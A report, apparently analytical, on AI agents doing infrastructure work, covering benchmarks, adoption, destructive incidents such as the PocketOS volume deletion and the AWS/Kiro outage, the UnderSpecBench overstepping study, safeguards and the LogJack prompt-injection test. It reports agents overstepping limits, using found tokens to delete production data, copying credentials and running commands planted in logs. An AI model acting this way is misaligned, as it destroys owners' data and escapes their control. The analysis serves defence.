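| Incident-Arena | Claude Opus 5: 35.7% | Claude Opus 5.5: 54.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gemini 3 Flash: 53.9% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 81.3% |

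All five rows show large gains, some within months. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, nine months after Gemini 3 Flash, and Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 by two months. NetConfArena and DiagDBench don't include two generations of the same model line, so the speed of improvement in router configuration and database repair is unknown.

The last row comes from the longest series of results on a fixed test. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published 76 results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 72 of them with the same harness. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 87.6 per cent. In Vals AI's earlier tests on version 2.0, GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 14.6 per cent.

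The two versions differ in 28 repaired tasks, so part of this rise could come from the repairs. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both versions to measure the effect. In about half of the repaired tasks, the instructions and the tests had disagreed. One test, for example, required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions never mentioned. The repairs raised some scores by more than ten points, but the order of the agents stayed nearly the same. On average, the new score was

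score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 · (score on 2.0)

This gives about 17 per cent for GPT-4.1, which is probably too high, because the two weakest agents in the study scored lower after the repairs. The repairs therefore explain only a few points of the 73-point gap between GPT-4.1 and Opus 5.5. Some of the rest may come from training on similar material, since the tasks are public and Ding and colleagues note that researchers already train models on tests of software set-up.

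The size of a gain in points depends on how hard the test is. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 9 points higher than Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 83.1 per cent against 74.5, but the two models are 49 points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Sonnet 5 had already solved most of the tasks in 2.1, the easier test, so its successor had less room to improve there. A layer of the stack where scores rise by 20 points a year is therefore not necessarily advancing faster than one where they rise by 10.

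Scores also depend on the harness and the time limit. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4 per cent in Vals AI's usual harness and 57.3 per cent in OpenAI's own Codex. Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between harnesses for GPT-5.4, which disappeared when they gave the agents more time. More than half of the failed attempts in their study had run out of time. An agent that takes two hours to set up a server would fail a test with a one-hour limit, but the server's owner might not mind the wait.

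The ability has also spread to cheap models. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash matched GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at an average cost of 2 cents per task, compared with 74 cents for GPT-5.5. The leading models come from three companies in two countries, and none is far ahead. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1.

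General measures of AI ability show a similar trend. The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the trend is only indirect evidence of progress in working with routers and databases.

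### How much companies use agents

By Pulumi's count, agents' share of deployments rose from almost nothing to a fifth in the year to May 2026. Joe Duffy, the company's founder, expected the share to pass half before the end of 2026. Vercel, which hosts web applications, first reported that coding agents started over 30 per cent of its deployments, and later raised the figure to more than 50 per cent as of September 2026.

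These shares are based on counts of events, which agents can inflate. Vercel creates a preview for every saved change to the code, so an agent that needs ten tries to get a page right can add ten deployments to the count, while a person who first tests the page on her own machine adds only one. Vercel also runs the servers and networks, so the agent has little infrastructure to configure. Its figure is good evidence that agents publish software without a person starting the deployment, but not that they can run the underlying systems.

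Vercel attributes its growth to agents, but its own figures suggest that agents made at most about 60 per cent of the additional deployments. Weekly deployments had doubled in three months when the agents' share stood at about 30 per cent. For every 100 deployments before, there were then 200, of which Vercel attributes about 60 to agents and 140 to people. People made at most 100 of the original 100, so their deployments grew by at least about 40 per cent, perhaps because they were publishing code that agents had written.

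Surveys ask companies directly, though the best-known ones also come from firms that sell infrastructure tools. Pulumi's *State of Agentic Infrastructure 2026* (2026) covers 510 engineers, two-thirds of them at software companies:

| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Use AI for code review in infrastructure work | 70% |
| Use AI in responding to incidents | 47% |
| Use AI to write infrastructure code | 29% |
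| Let agents change production with a person's approval | 62% |
| Let agents change production on their own | 19% |

Production means the live system that customers use. At most of these companies, an agent reviews and proposes changes, and a person approves them. That fits the benchmark results, in which agents found faults more reliably than they repaired them.

Pulumi also reports that agents generate half or more of the infrastructure code for 45 per cent of respondents, which can't be true if only 29 per cent use AI to write any. But Pulumi asked how much infrastructure *work* agents do, which can include reviewing code, so the 45 per cent probably covers more than writing code.

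Puppet's *From Experimentation to Autonomy* (2026) found that 66 per cent of organisations use AI somewhere in infrastructure work, while only 4 per cent of engineers in Pulumi's sample use no AI. The difference probably reflects whom each company asked more than a real change. Self-assessment is also a weak measure. In Spacelift's *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report* (2026), 86 per cent of infrastructure leaders said they were confident in how they govern AI, but only 30 per cent had a formal policy.

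### Why infrastructure lags behind application code

The usual evidence for a lag is that GPT-4 did far worse on Terraform than on Python. The gap is real but probably smaller than GPT-4's scores suggest. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that only 59 per cent of the reference answers in the original IaC-Eval passed the plan step. A test with so many broken answers is likely to reject some good answers from a model. On Jouini's corrected version, GPT-5.4 still failed more than a third of the tasks on its first attempt.

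One explanation is that models have seen too little good infrastructure code. Companies keep most of theirs private because it describes how their systems work. Tarasova and colleagues add that most public projects lack thorough tests. They had to write tests for every task in SWE-InfraBench, and an engineer could finish only about five tasks a day. Without tests, an AI company can't easily train a model by letting it try and rewarding what works. But a lack of examples can't fully explain the lag. Tarasova and colleagues found that tasks taken from public projects were no easier than those they had written from scratch, and models can look up much of what they haven't learned.

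Slow and costly feedback better explains the lag in the deeper layers. A programmer's tests take seconds and cost almost nothing, but a new cloud database takes minutes to create, and testing a system for the Christmas rush requires realistic simulated customer traffic. Gao and colleagues needed physical machines with remote power control for some of their 12 tasks, because a container can't simulate a computer that has to be switched back on. AI companies will be able to run millions of practice attempts much sooner for work that fits in a container. If this explanation is right, agents should improve fastest at writing container images and Terraform files, and later at handling storage clusters and physical networks. There are too few fixed tests to check this prediction.

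Agents also stop when the visible part of a system looks healthy. In InfraBench, 15 of the 18 combinations of model and harness missed settings stored in a configuration database that the usual status commands don't show. In one task, a limit on a single disk kept slowing a storage cluster after the agent had repaired everything visible. In another, some agents saw the word "approved" beside a server's identity and didn't check the key behind it, which was out of date. Application code has hidden state too, but a programmer can usually read all the code in one place.

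Agents can destroy data just by inspecting it. In one InfraBench task, the agent must rescue data from a small database whose latest changes are still in a separate log file. Opening the database can trigger a cleanup of that log, which discards the data the agent needs. Thirteen of the 18 combinations tested made this mistake at least once. A careful administrator copies the files first, and a single line of instructions could get an agent to do the same.

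In other cases the agent lacks information or access. Opus 5 failed only one task in its first batch of 12 on FDE-Bench, and that task's description didn't mention that the grader would download the finished image from a registry. Three of the seven models in the main comparison solved the task anyway, as did a junior engineer working with Sonnet 5. Jouini's remaining policy failures had similar causes, as did the failure of the agent that couldn't see a database's locks.

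In Jouini's results, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 added 21 points on the Terraform tasks. Giving GPT-4o access to documentation added 29, so the older model with documentation beat the newer one without it. Missing information therefore explains at least as much of the lag in writing cloud configurations as missing skill does. It explains less of the lag on live systems, because the agents in InfraBench had administrator rights and could have found the hidden settings, but most didn't look for them.

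### Infrastructure in ordinary programming languages

Duffy argues that the lag will disappear on its own if companies describe their infrastructure in languages such as Python. Models are good at code because they have learned from a lot of it and can use compilers and tests to find their mistakes. Pulumi represents a server as an object in a Python program and a link between two resources as a reference, so an agent can handle a request for infrastructure by writing code. The program then previews the real changes, which lets the agent correct its mistakes. On this view, whenever models get better at coding, they also get better at infrastructure work, at no cost to Pulumi or its customers.

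He supports this with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to Python projects. The best models scored 33 per cent in August 2024 and 86 per cent in 2026. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well, partly because some of the problems were in models' training data, which makes that progress less certain. Still, few people doubt that models have become much better at programming.

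The fixed tests support half of Duffy's argument. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, general models improved at infrastructure work without special training for each layer. But GPT-5.4 gained 21 points using Terraform's own language, which Duffy considers a handicap, so progress in coding seems to carry over to infrastructure whichever language describes it.

There is still little evidence that ordinary programming languages give agents an extra advantage. Older models failed most of the Python edits in SWE-InfraBench, and the growth in Pulumi's own deployments may only reflect that more of its customers use agents. Terraform users have probably seen similar growth, and Terraform also previews changes. Neither an ordinary language nor Terraform's own makes it easier to find a setting that no file records.

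### Five layers in a row

The mug shop works only if every layer works. If an agent succeeds at each layer with probability p, and the layers are independent, it gets all five right with probability

P = p · p · p · p · p = p⁵

If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each of five layers, and failures are independent, it would fail to deliver a working shop about two times in five (0.9⁵ = 0.59), despite looking reliable in each benchmark. Cutting the error rate per layer fivefold, to 2 per cent, would reduce that to about one time in ten (0.98⁵ = 0.90).

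Older results fit this pattern. Multiplying the best agent's pass rates on the four kinds of task in DevOps-Gym gives 0.3 per cent, and no agent completed a chain of all four.

Treating the layers' failures as independent is only a rough assumption, because mistakes often share a cause. If the agent overlooks the word "private" in the owner's request, it may open the database, the firewall and the file storage together. If each of the five layers fails in 10 of 100 attempts, the number of fully successful attempts can range from 50, when no two failures coincide, to 90, when they all fall in the same ten attempts. Shared causes push the true number above the estimate of 59.

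InfraBench shows that failures can cluster strongly in particular tasks. Fable 5 completed 77.8 per cent of its attempts perfectly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Fable 5 would be expected to complete 98.9 per cent of tasks perfectly at least once in three attempts. It did so in only 10 of 12 tasks, and more retries might not have helped with the other two. Switching to a different model may help more than retrying. On FDE-Bench, 92.6 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one of the seven models, while the best model alone solved 75 per cent.

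The multiplication becomes exact if each rate counts only the attempts that got that far. Jouini's figures for GPT-4o make this possible for the three checks on a Terraform file:

| GPT-4o | Passed schema | Of these, passed plan | Of these, passed policy | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 59.1% | 86.4% | 81.1% | 41.4% |
| With documentation | 85.5% | 88.1% | 93.6% | 70.4% |
| With documentation and retries | 95.7% | 96.1% | 91.8% | 84.4% |

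The policy rate fell slightly because retries let harder files reach that stage. A company that improves one layer may therefore see the next one appear to get worse.

Feedback changes the calculation more than anything else. Let q be the share of mistakes that the agent both notices and repairs before it moves on. Its success rate per layer then rises from p to

p + (1 − p) · q

If p is 90 per cent and q is 80 per cent, the new rate is 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.98. An agent that catches and repairs four out of five of its mistakes raises the chance of a working shop from 59 to 90 per cent, even if its first attempts don't improve.

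However, the agent can only repair mistakes that its checks detect. A test order at the end fails if a port is blocked or a password is missing, but it goes through even if the database is open to the internet. If the agent runs no other check, q is zero for mistakes like the open database.

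## Permissions, destructive mistakes and how to limit them

An agent can't repair every mistake it makes. If it leaves the mug shop's order database open to the internet, the owner can still close it, but if it deletes the database and every backup, trying again won't bring the orders back. How much damage one mistake does depends mostly on the agent's permissions and on whether someone else has to approve its actions first.

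### One agent with every key

Suppose the mug shop has grown into a company with separate network, database and security staff. The test version of the shop can't log in to its database, and a developer wants to delete the test disk and start again. He doesn't have permission to delete disks, so he asks the database administrator. She checks the disk and sees that it holds the live orders. The exchange takes half a day, most of it spent waiting.

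An agent with rights on every layer could delete that disk within seconds. A fault in the test version would then lead to the loss of all orders, and of the backups too if the same account controls them. The agent might also change firewall rules or DNS records while trying to restore the shop, so the staff would have to work out how several layers had been configured before.

Under the older arrangement, separation of duties, nobody can complete a dangerous change alone. It was slow, but it made people explain their changes to each other. Willison (2026), in *257 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who thinks much of this friction was waste but some of it showed people whether they still agreed about how a system worked. A company could have a second agent review the first one's changes, but if both run on the same model and read the same files, they may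 share a misunderstanding. Willison also argues that an agent should never be the one responsible for a project, because only people can take accountability for what they do.

An agent has the permissions of any credential it can find. If the owner gives it a read-only login but leaves an administrator's key in a file on the same computer, the agent effectively has administrator permissions.

### The PocketOS deletion

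PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a hosting provider. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an agent deleted that database. It was running in the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

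1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it came across a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
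4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, which required no confirmation. The volume held production data.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared as well. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

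Railway's version, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the token on the user's machine. It differs from Crane's on three points:

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have limited the token? | No, every token has full rights | Yes, to one workspace, project or environment |
| Were the backups gone? | Yes, along with the volume | No, they only looked unavailable, and Railway also had off-site copies |
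| Could Railway recover the data? | Railway still had no answer after 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

Crane wrote his post while the data was still missing. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full". The damage was therefore mainly a few days of disruption and emergency work, though nobody at PocketOS could have known on the first day that the data would be recovered.

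Railway and PocketOS are each partly right about the token. Railway did offer narrower tokens, but it concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. The narrower tokens limit where a token works, and Railway describes limits on what a token can do only for outside apps that a user authorises. A token restricted to the production environment could therefore probably still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses.

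Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent, asked for an explanation, said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its safety rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about this part because it comes from the chatbot itself. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and it can sound right without giving the real cause. The request to Railway is better evidence, because both companies published it. The rule the agent quoted mentions only destructive *git* commands, which change stored versions of code, so it didn't literally forbid deleting a volume.

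### Production mistaken for a test system

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied a small website's production database while redesigning some of the site's pages. The only source for this is the developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands on its own.

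The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's schema, to compare two versions of the schema. Prisma needs a shadow database for this, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the project's migration files. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma reset all 22 production tables. Two of them disappeared because the old migration files didn't include them. The agent then stopped and reported what it had done. The site was a personal project, and the developer could restore much of the data from backups and other copies.

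The same month, several developers complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files without being asked to. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a company head who lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup and a developer who lost a production database when the agent ran "destructive integration tests". According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, the head of OpenAI's Codex team said that this almost always happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The agent tried to point `HOME`, the variable that stores the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This could happen, for example, if the change applied to only one command and the agent deleted `$HOME` in the next.

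This explains the emptied Mac better than the lost database, which would have had to be in the same folder. The Decoder reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare. Vaughan adds that no reported deletion happened with the sandbox or approval prompts turned on, but a handful of social media complaints isn't enough evidence to tell how much safer those modes are.

Before the release, OpenAI had found similar behaviour in its own tests. In a test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's changes while completing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, below GPT-5.5's 0.88. In one internal case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others, stopped their running programs and removed folders of work in progress. In another case, it copied login tokens from a hidden cache to a different machine to keep a job running,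 much as the PocketOS agent used a token meant for something else. OpenAI said that serious cases were more common than with GPT-5.5 but still rare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI produced these figures itself, from its own tasks.

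### The disputed AWS interruption

Amazon disputes press reports of an incident involving its own agent, Kiro. According to The Standard's summary, the Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that customers lost access for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the Financial Times's sources, who called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

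Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and caused by user error. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said the report of a second outage was false. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

Amazon confirms an interruption and seems to accept that AI tools were involved, since it calls their involvement a coincidence. Only unnamed sources report the 13-hour duration and the decision to delete the environment. As a remedy, Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production, which restores some separation of duties.

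### Vague instructions

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, list other agents that took irreversible actions on production systems, including Replit's, which deleted a production database in 2025. They see vague instructions as one of the main causes. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, measures what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. It varies three things, shown here with an example from the mug shop:

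| What varies | Levels | Clear or contained | Vague or far-reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 4 | "Delete the disk" | "Deal with the disk" |
| Target | 4 | "`shop-test-2`" | "The old one" |
| Blast radius | 2 | A disk in a test system | A disk that live services share |

These levels give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, or 2,208 prompts. The tasks include deleting old code branches, restarting deployments and silencing alerts. The versions of a task differ only in wording, with the same system and correct action. The agents worked in isolated containers with real tools such as git and simulated versions of heavier ones such as Kubernetes. They didn't have to ask for confirmation. A program compared the system before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

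| Agent and model | Acted | Acted correctly | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, when it acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
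| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, but that counts only the runs in which the agent acted. The difference matters when comparing agents. DeepSeek V4 and Claude Code both crossed a boundary in 55.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, but DeepSeek acted far more often and hardly ever asked, so it completed more tasks correctly and also did more damage.

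Vague descriptions of the target caused the most errors. When the instruction named the exact object, 67.9 per cent of actions were correct and 9.6 per cent hit a wrong target. With the vaguest description, only 8.6 per cent were correct and 75.1 per cent hit a wrong target. Describing the action vaguely had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent.

The amount of possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0 per cent when it described a shared or production system. Ji and colleagues suggest that a warning about damage doesn't give an agent anything definite to ask about, as a missing target does.

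Infrastructure tasks were also the most dangerous. Agents exceeded their scope in 59.8 per cent of runs on deployments and network traffic and in 77.2 per cent on infrastructure settings and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6 per cent in other categories. Unlike deleting a code branch, changing a shared routing rule can affect every service that uses it.

These rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in daily use, because the instructions were deliberately vague and nobody supervised the agents. Two of the three models are small and cheap, and stronger models may ask more often. The test may also be too strict. Even with an exactly named target, 31.4 per cent of actions exceeded the scope, and Ji and colleagues accept that people could disagree about the minimum scope of a few tasks. The comparison between clear and vague targets is more reliable. An owner can easily remove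 the main source of error by writing `shop-test-2` instead of "the old disk".

The harness also affects how often a model asks the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex but in only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking questions, though they didn't test this.

### Granting access in steps

The mug shop's owner should begin with an account that lets the agent read settings, logs and measurements but change nothing. She also has to remove all other keys from the computer where the agent runs. Once its diagnoses have proved useful, she can let it make changes in a separate test account, with a credential that expires after an hour.

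In production, the agent never receives a credential that can change anything. It submits a Terraform file to the deployment pipeline, which holds the credential. The pipeline calculates the plan, checks it against written rules, and asks a person to approve any change that deletes or replaces stored data. The engineers Senja and colleagues interviewed wanted to extend an agent's permissions in similar steps.

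The owner also needs protection in case one of these steps fails. In AWS, a rule that denies an action overrides every rule that allows it:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
    "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot",
    "ec2:DeleteVolume"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

An account with this rule can't delete a managed database, a snapshot of one, or a disk. The agent must not be able to edit permissions, or it could remove the rule. The rule doesn't block `DROP TABLE`, because the agent sends that command to PostgreSQL, not AWS, so the agent's database login needs its own limits.

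Each safeguard would have helped in some of the incidents:

| Safeguard | Case it would probably have stopped or limited | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access first | Opus 5: a login that can only read can't reset tables | A person has to make every change |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | PocketOS: the token would have expired, or worked only for web addresses | Someone has to work out the permissions, and tasks fail when one is missing |
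| Separate environments | Opus 5: the agent would not have had the production address. GPT-5.6: a sandbox would have protected the home folder | A second system to pay for and keep similar to the first |
| Plan review | Kiro, if the Financial Times is right: a reviewer could have refused to delete the environment | A few minutes per change, and the reviewer's attention |
| Policy checks | PocketOS, if Railway had applied a rule against deleting production volumes | Someone has to write the rules, and some legitimate deletions have to wait |
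| Deletion delays | PocketOS: Crane could have undone the deletion himself | Storage for data that nobody wants, and slower removal of personal data |
| Independent backups | PocketOS and Opus 5: only changes since the last backup would have been lost | Storage, and time to test that the backups work |

Separate environments work only if the credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token worked in both staging and production. Railway now rents out isolated virtual machines for coding agents, but Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) notes that users can connect them to the private network that links their existing databases. An agent in such a machine can't delete the user's own files, but once connected it may be able to reach live orders in those databases.

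After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay from the dashboard to the API. The delay covers whole volumes and projects, but not data deleted inside a running database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, reported deleting a group of tables this way, and another user replied that Railway could do nothing without a backup. Point-in-time recovery can undo such a deletion by returning the database to its state just before the mistake. In September 2026, Railway offered it for MySQL in early access.

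Railway also recommends its MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use, and no token is stored on disk. These are improvements, but an agent that also has a shell can still use a key it finds elsewhere, and it can call a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

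Instructions in a prompt can help, but they don't belong in the table. The PocketOS project had safety rules, and Techzine concludes from the case that such rules don't work as enforceable controls. An agent can't take an action it lacks permission for, even if it misreads every instruction.

### How often a mistake gets through

If an agent makes *n* changes a day, a share *r* of them are destructive mistakes, and a check catches a share *c* of those, then the number that gets through each day is

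n · r · (1 − c)

Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day and 0.1 per cent of them are destructive mistakes. Without a check, that is an average of 0.2 mistakes a day, or one every five days. A check that catches 95 per cent of them leaves 0.01 a day, or one every hundred days. If deletion delays and backups can undo 90 per cent of the remaining mistakes, the company suffers a permanent loss once every thousand days.

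These figures are averages, and even with the check, the chance of at least one destructive mistake in a given month is about 26 per cent. The multiplication also assumes that the delays and backups fail independently of the check. If one stolen or misplaced key can be used to switch off the check and delete the backups, both can fail together.

The assumed error rate of 0.1 per cent is not extreme. In 648 attempts at InfraBench tasks, agents ran at least three commands that destroyed files, though the tasks were harder than most everyday changes.

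The 95 per cent catch rate is harder to achieve if a tired person does the checking. Reviewing 200 changes a day at a minute each takes more than three hours, and the reviewer sees a destructive one only about once a week. After hundreds of harmless requests, people start to approve changes without reading them, a problem engineers call approval fatigue. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 95 to 50 per cent, a destructive mistake gets through every ten days instead of every hundred.

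Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if only one change in a thousand were destructive, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. It does show why people stop reading the prompts, since approving is almost always the right answer.

An automatic check isn't subject to fatigue as a human reviewer is, but it can produce too many alarms. If it flags 2 per cent of harmless changes, the owner gets about four false alarms a day and one real one every five days. It therefore makes sense to ask her to review only changes that nobody can undo. If there are three of those a day, she has time to read each one and look up the disk it affects.

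The confirmation prompt also has to reach a person. One of Crane's demands is a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that demand, because an agent can type a name as easily as it can send a request. His other suggestions, such as approval by text message, would work as long as the agent can't read the messages.

### Whether the model or the platform is at fault

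After each incident, the companies disagreed about who was to blame. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off discussing the model's role. Railway accepted that its API needed changing but also said the agent's interpretation of the task had drifted. Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions.

The best evidence against the platform comes from another Railway customer, who reported in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API request. That was on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The request was therefore dangerous whether a person or an agent sent it.

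But a dangerous request does harm only if a person or an agent sends it. Responding to Amazon's defence, Gizmodo notes that a person could have made the same error, but that in this case an agent made it. It-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes a developer who lost his production database to GPT-5.6 Sol and said this had never happened to him with any other model. Models differ in caution. With the same tasks and harness in UnderSpecBench, DeepSeek V4 consulted the user in 1.7 per cent of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3 per cent.

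Users share some responsibility. PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says his company didn't know how much the token could do. That is a fair complaint about Railway, but it doesn't explain the lack of a recent outside backup.

The calculation above suggests that companies should fix permissions, deletion delays and backups first. If a better model halved the rate of destructive mistakes, as Astra roughly halved the number of serious flags in OpenAI's simulation, a company without a check would have one mistake every ten days instead of every five. A check that catches 95 per cent of mistakes prevents far more, and it keeps working when the company changes models. Permissions, deletion delays and backups also limit the damage from deliberate attacks.

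Permissions can't prevent every mistake. The user who asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines had to let it delete machines. When it couldn't find those three, it should have asked which ones the user meant. The permission could have been limited to the three named machines, but someone would have had to set that up just for this task. For routine work like this, a company relies on the model to ask when it is unsure, and on a recent backup in case it doesn't.

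## Attacks on infrastructure agents and attacks made with them

The deletions at PocketOS and on the small website were accidents. An attacker who wants to delete or copy the mug shop's orders can try to steal a credential, as attackers did long before agents existed, or try to get the owner's agent to do the work. The second method requires no password, because the agent already has one, so the attacker only has to get the agent to read the right text.

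### Text that outsiders can write

An ordinary monitoring program treats a log entry as data to count or search, never as instructions. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and has to distinguish them. In a prompt injection, an outsider writes text that the model mistakes for an instruction.

Many of the texts that an infrastructure agent reads for its work come partly from outsiders:

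| What the agent reads | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Logs and error reports | Anyone who can send the shop a request |
| Support tickets | Any customer |
| Code repositories | Anyone who can propose a change |
| Messages from installed packages | The package's maintainers, or someone who has taken over their account |
| Descriptions and results of MCP tools | Whoever runs the MCP server |

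Logs are the least obvious way for an attacker's text to reach an agent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating intrusions, points out that a cloud provider records whatever the sender of a request chose, including file names and the label a browser gives itself. If a customer's delivery note makes the mug shop's checkout fail, the error message in the log will often contain the note, and the agent that investigates the failure will read it.

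In a company with separate network and database staff, an attacker who deceives the network engineer gets at most a bad firewall rule. An attacker who deceives an agent with rights on every layer could make it open the firewall, copy the orders and delete the backups in one run. Strangers can reach the delivery note more easily than any other part of the shop, and the agent that reads it holds the shop's most powerful permissions.

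### A test with planted commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether eight models would run commands planted in text stored on AWS. The benchmark contains 32 realistic logs, error reports and similar records, each with a planted command. Some of the commands would have widened an account's permissions, and others would have run the attacker's own program. Each model acted as a debugging assistant that could read the records and run commands, but the harness intercepted every command before it took effect. Each model was tested five times on each record, for a total of 160 attempts. Shah also tested ten harmless records, five times each.

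| Model | Ran the planted command | Same, when told not to carry out fixes | Noticed the attack | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
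| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 0% |

Agents didn't always stop when they noticed an attack. Opus 4.6 noticed four out of five attacks but still ran the planted command in 14 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. Crude attacks were also easier to resist than those resembling a routine repair note. GPT-4o refused one crude attack in all five attempts but obeyed one that resembled a repair note in all five.

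Llama's 44 per cent on harmless records is a problem even without an attacker. Some of these records described a resolved incident and the steps taken to resolve it. An agent that repeats those steps weeks later could undo newer work.

Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command in 160 attempts, the best result in the table, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent. An attacker can send a web shop as many requests as they like, and if each had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred requests would be about 90 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 also ran dangerous commands of its own choosing in 19.4 per cent of attempts with planted text and in none with harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it.

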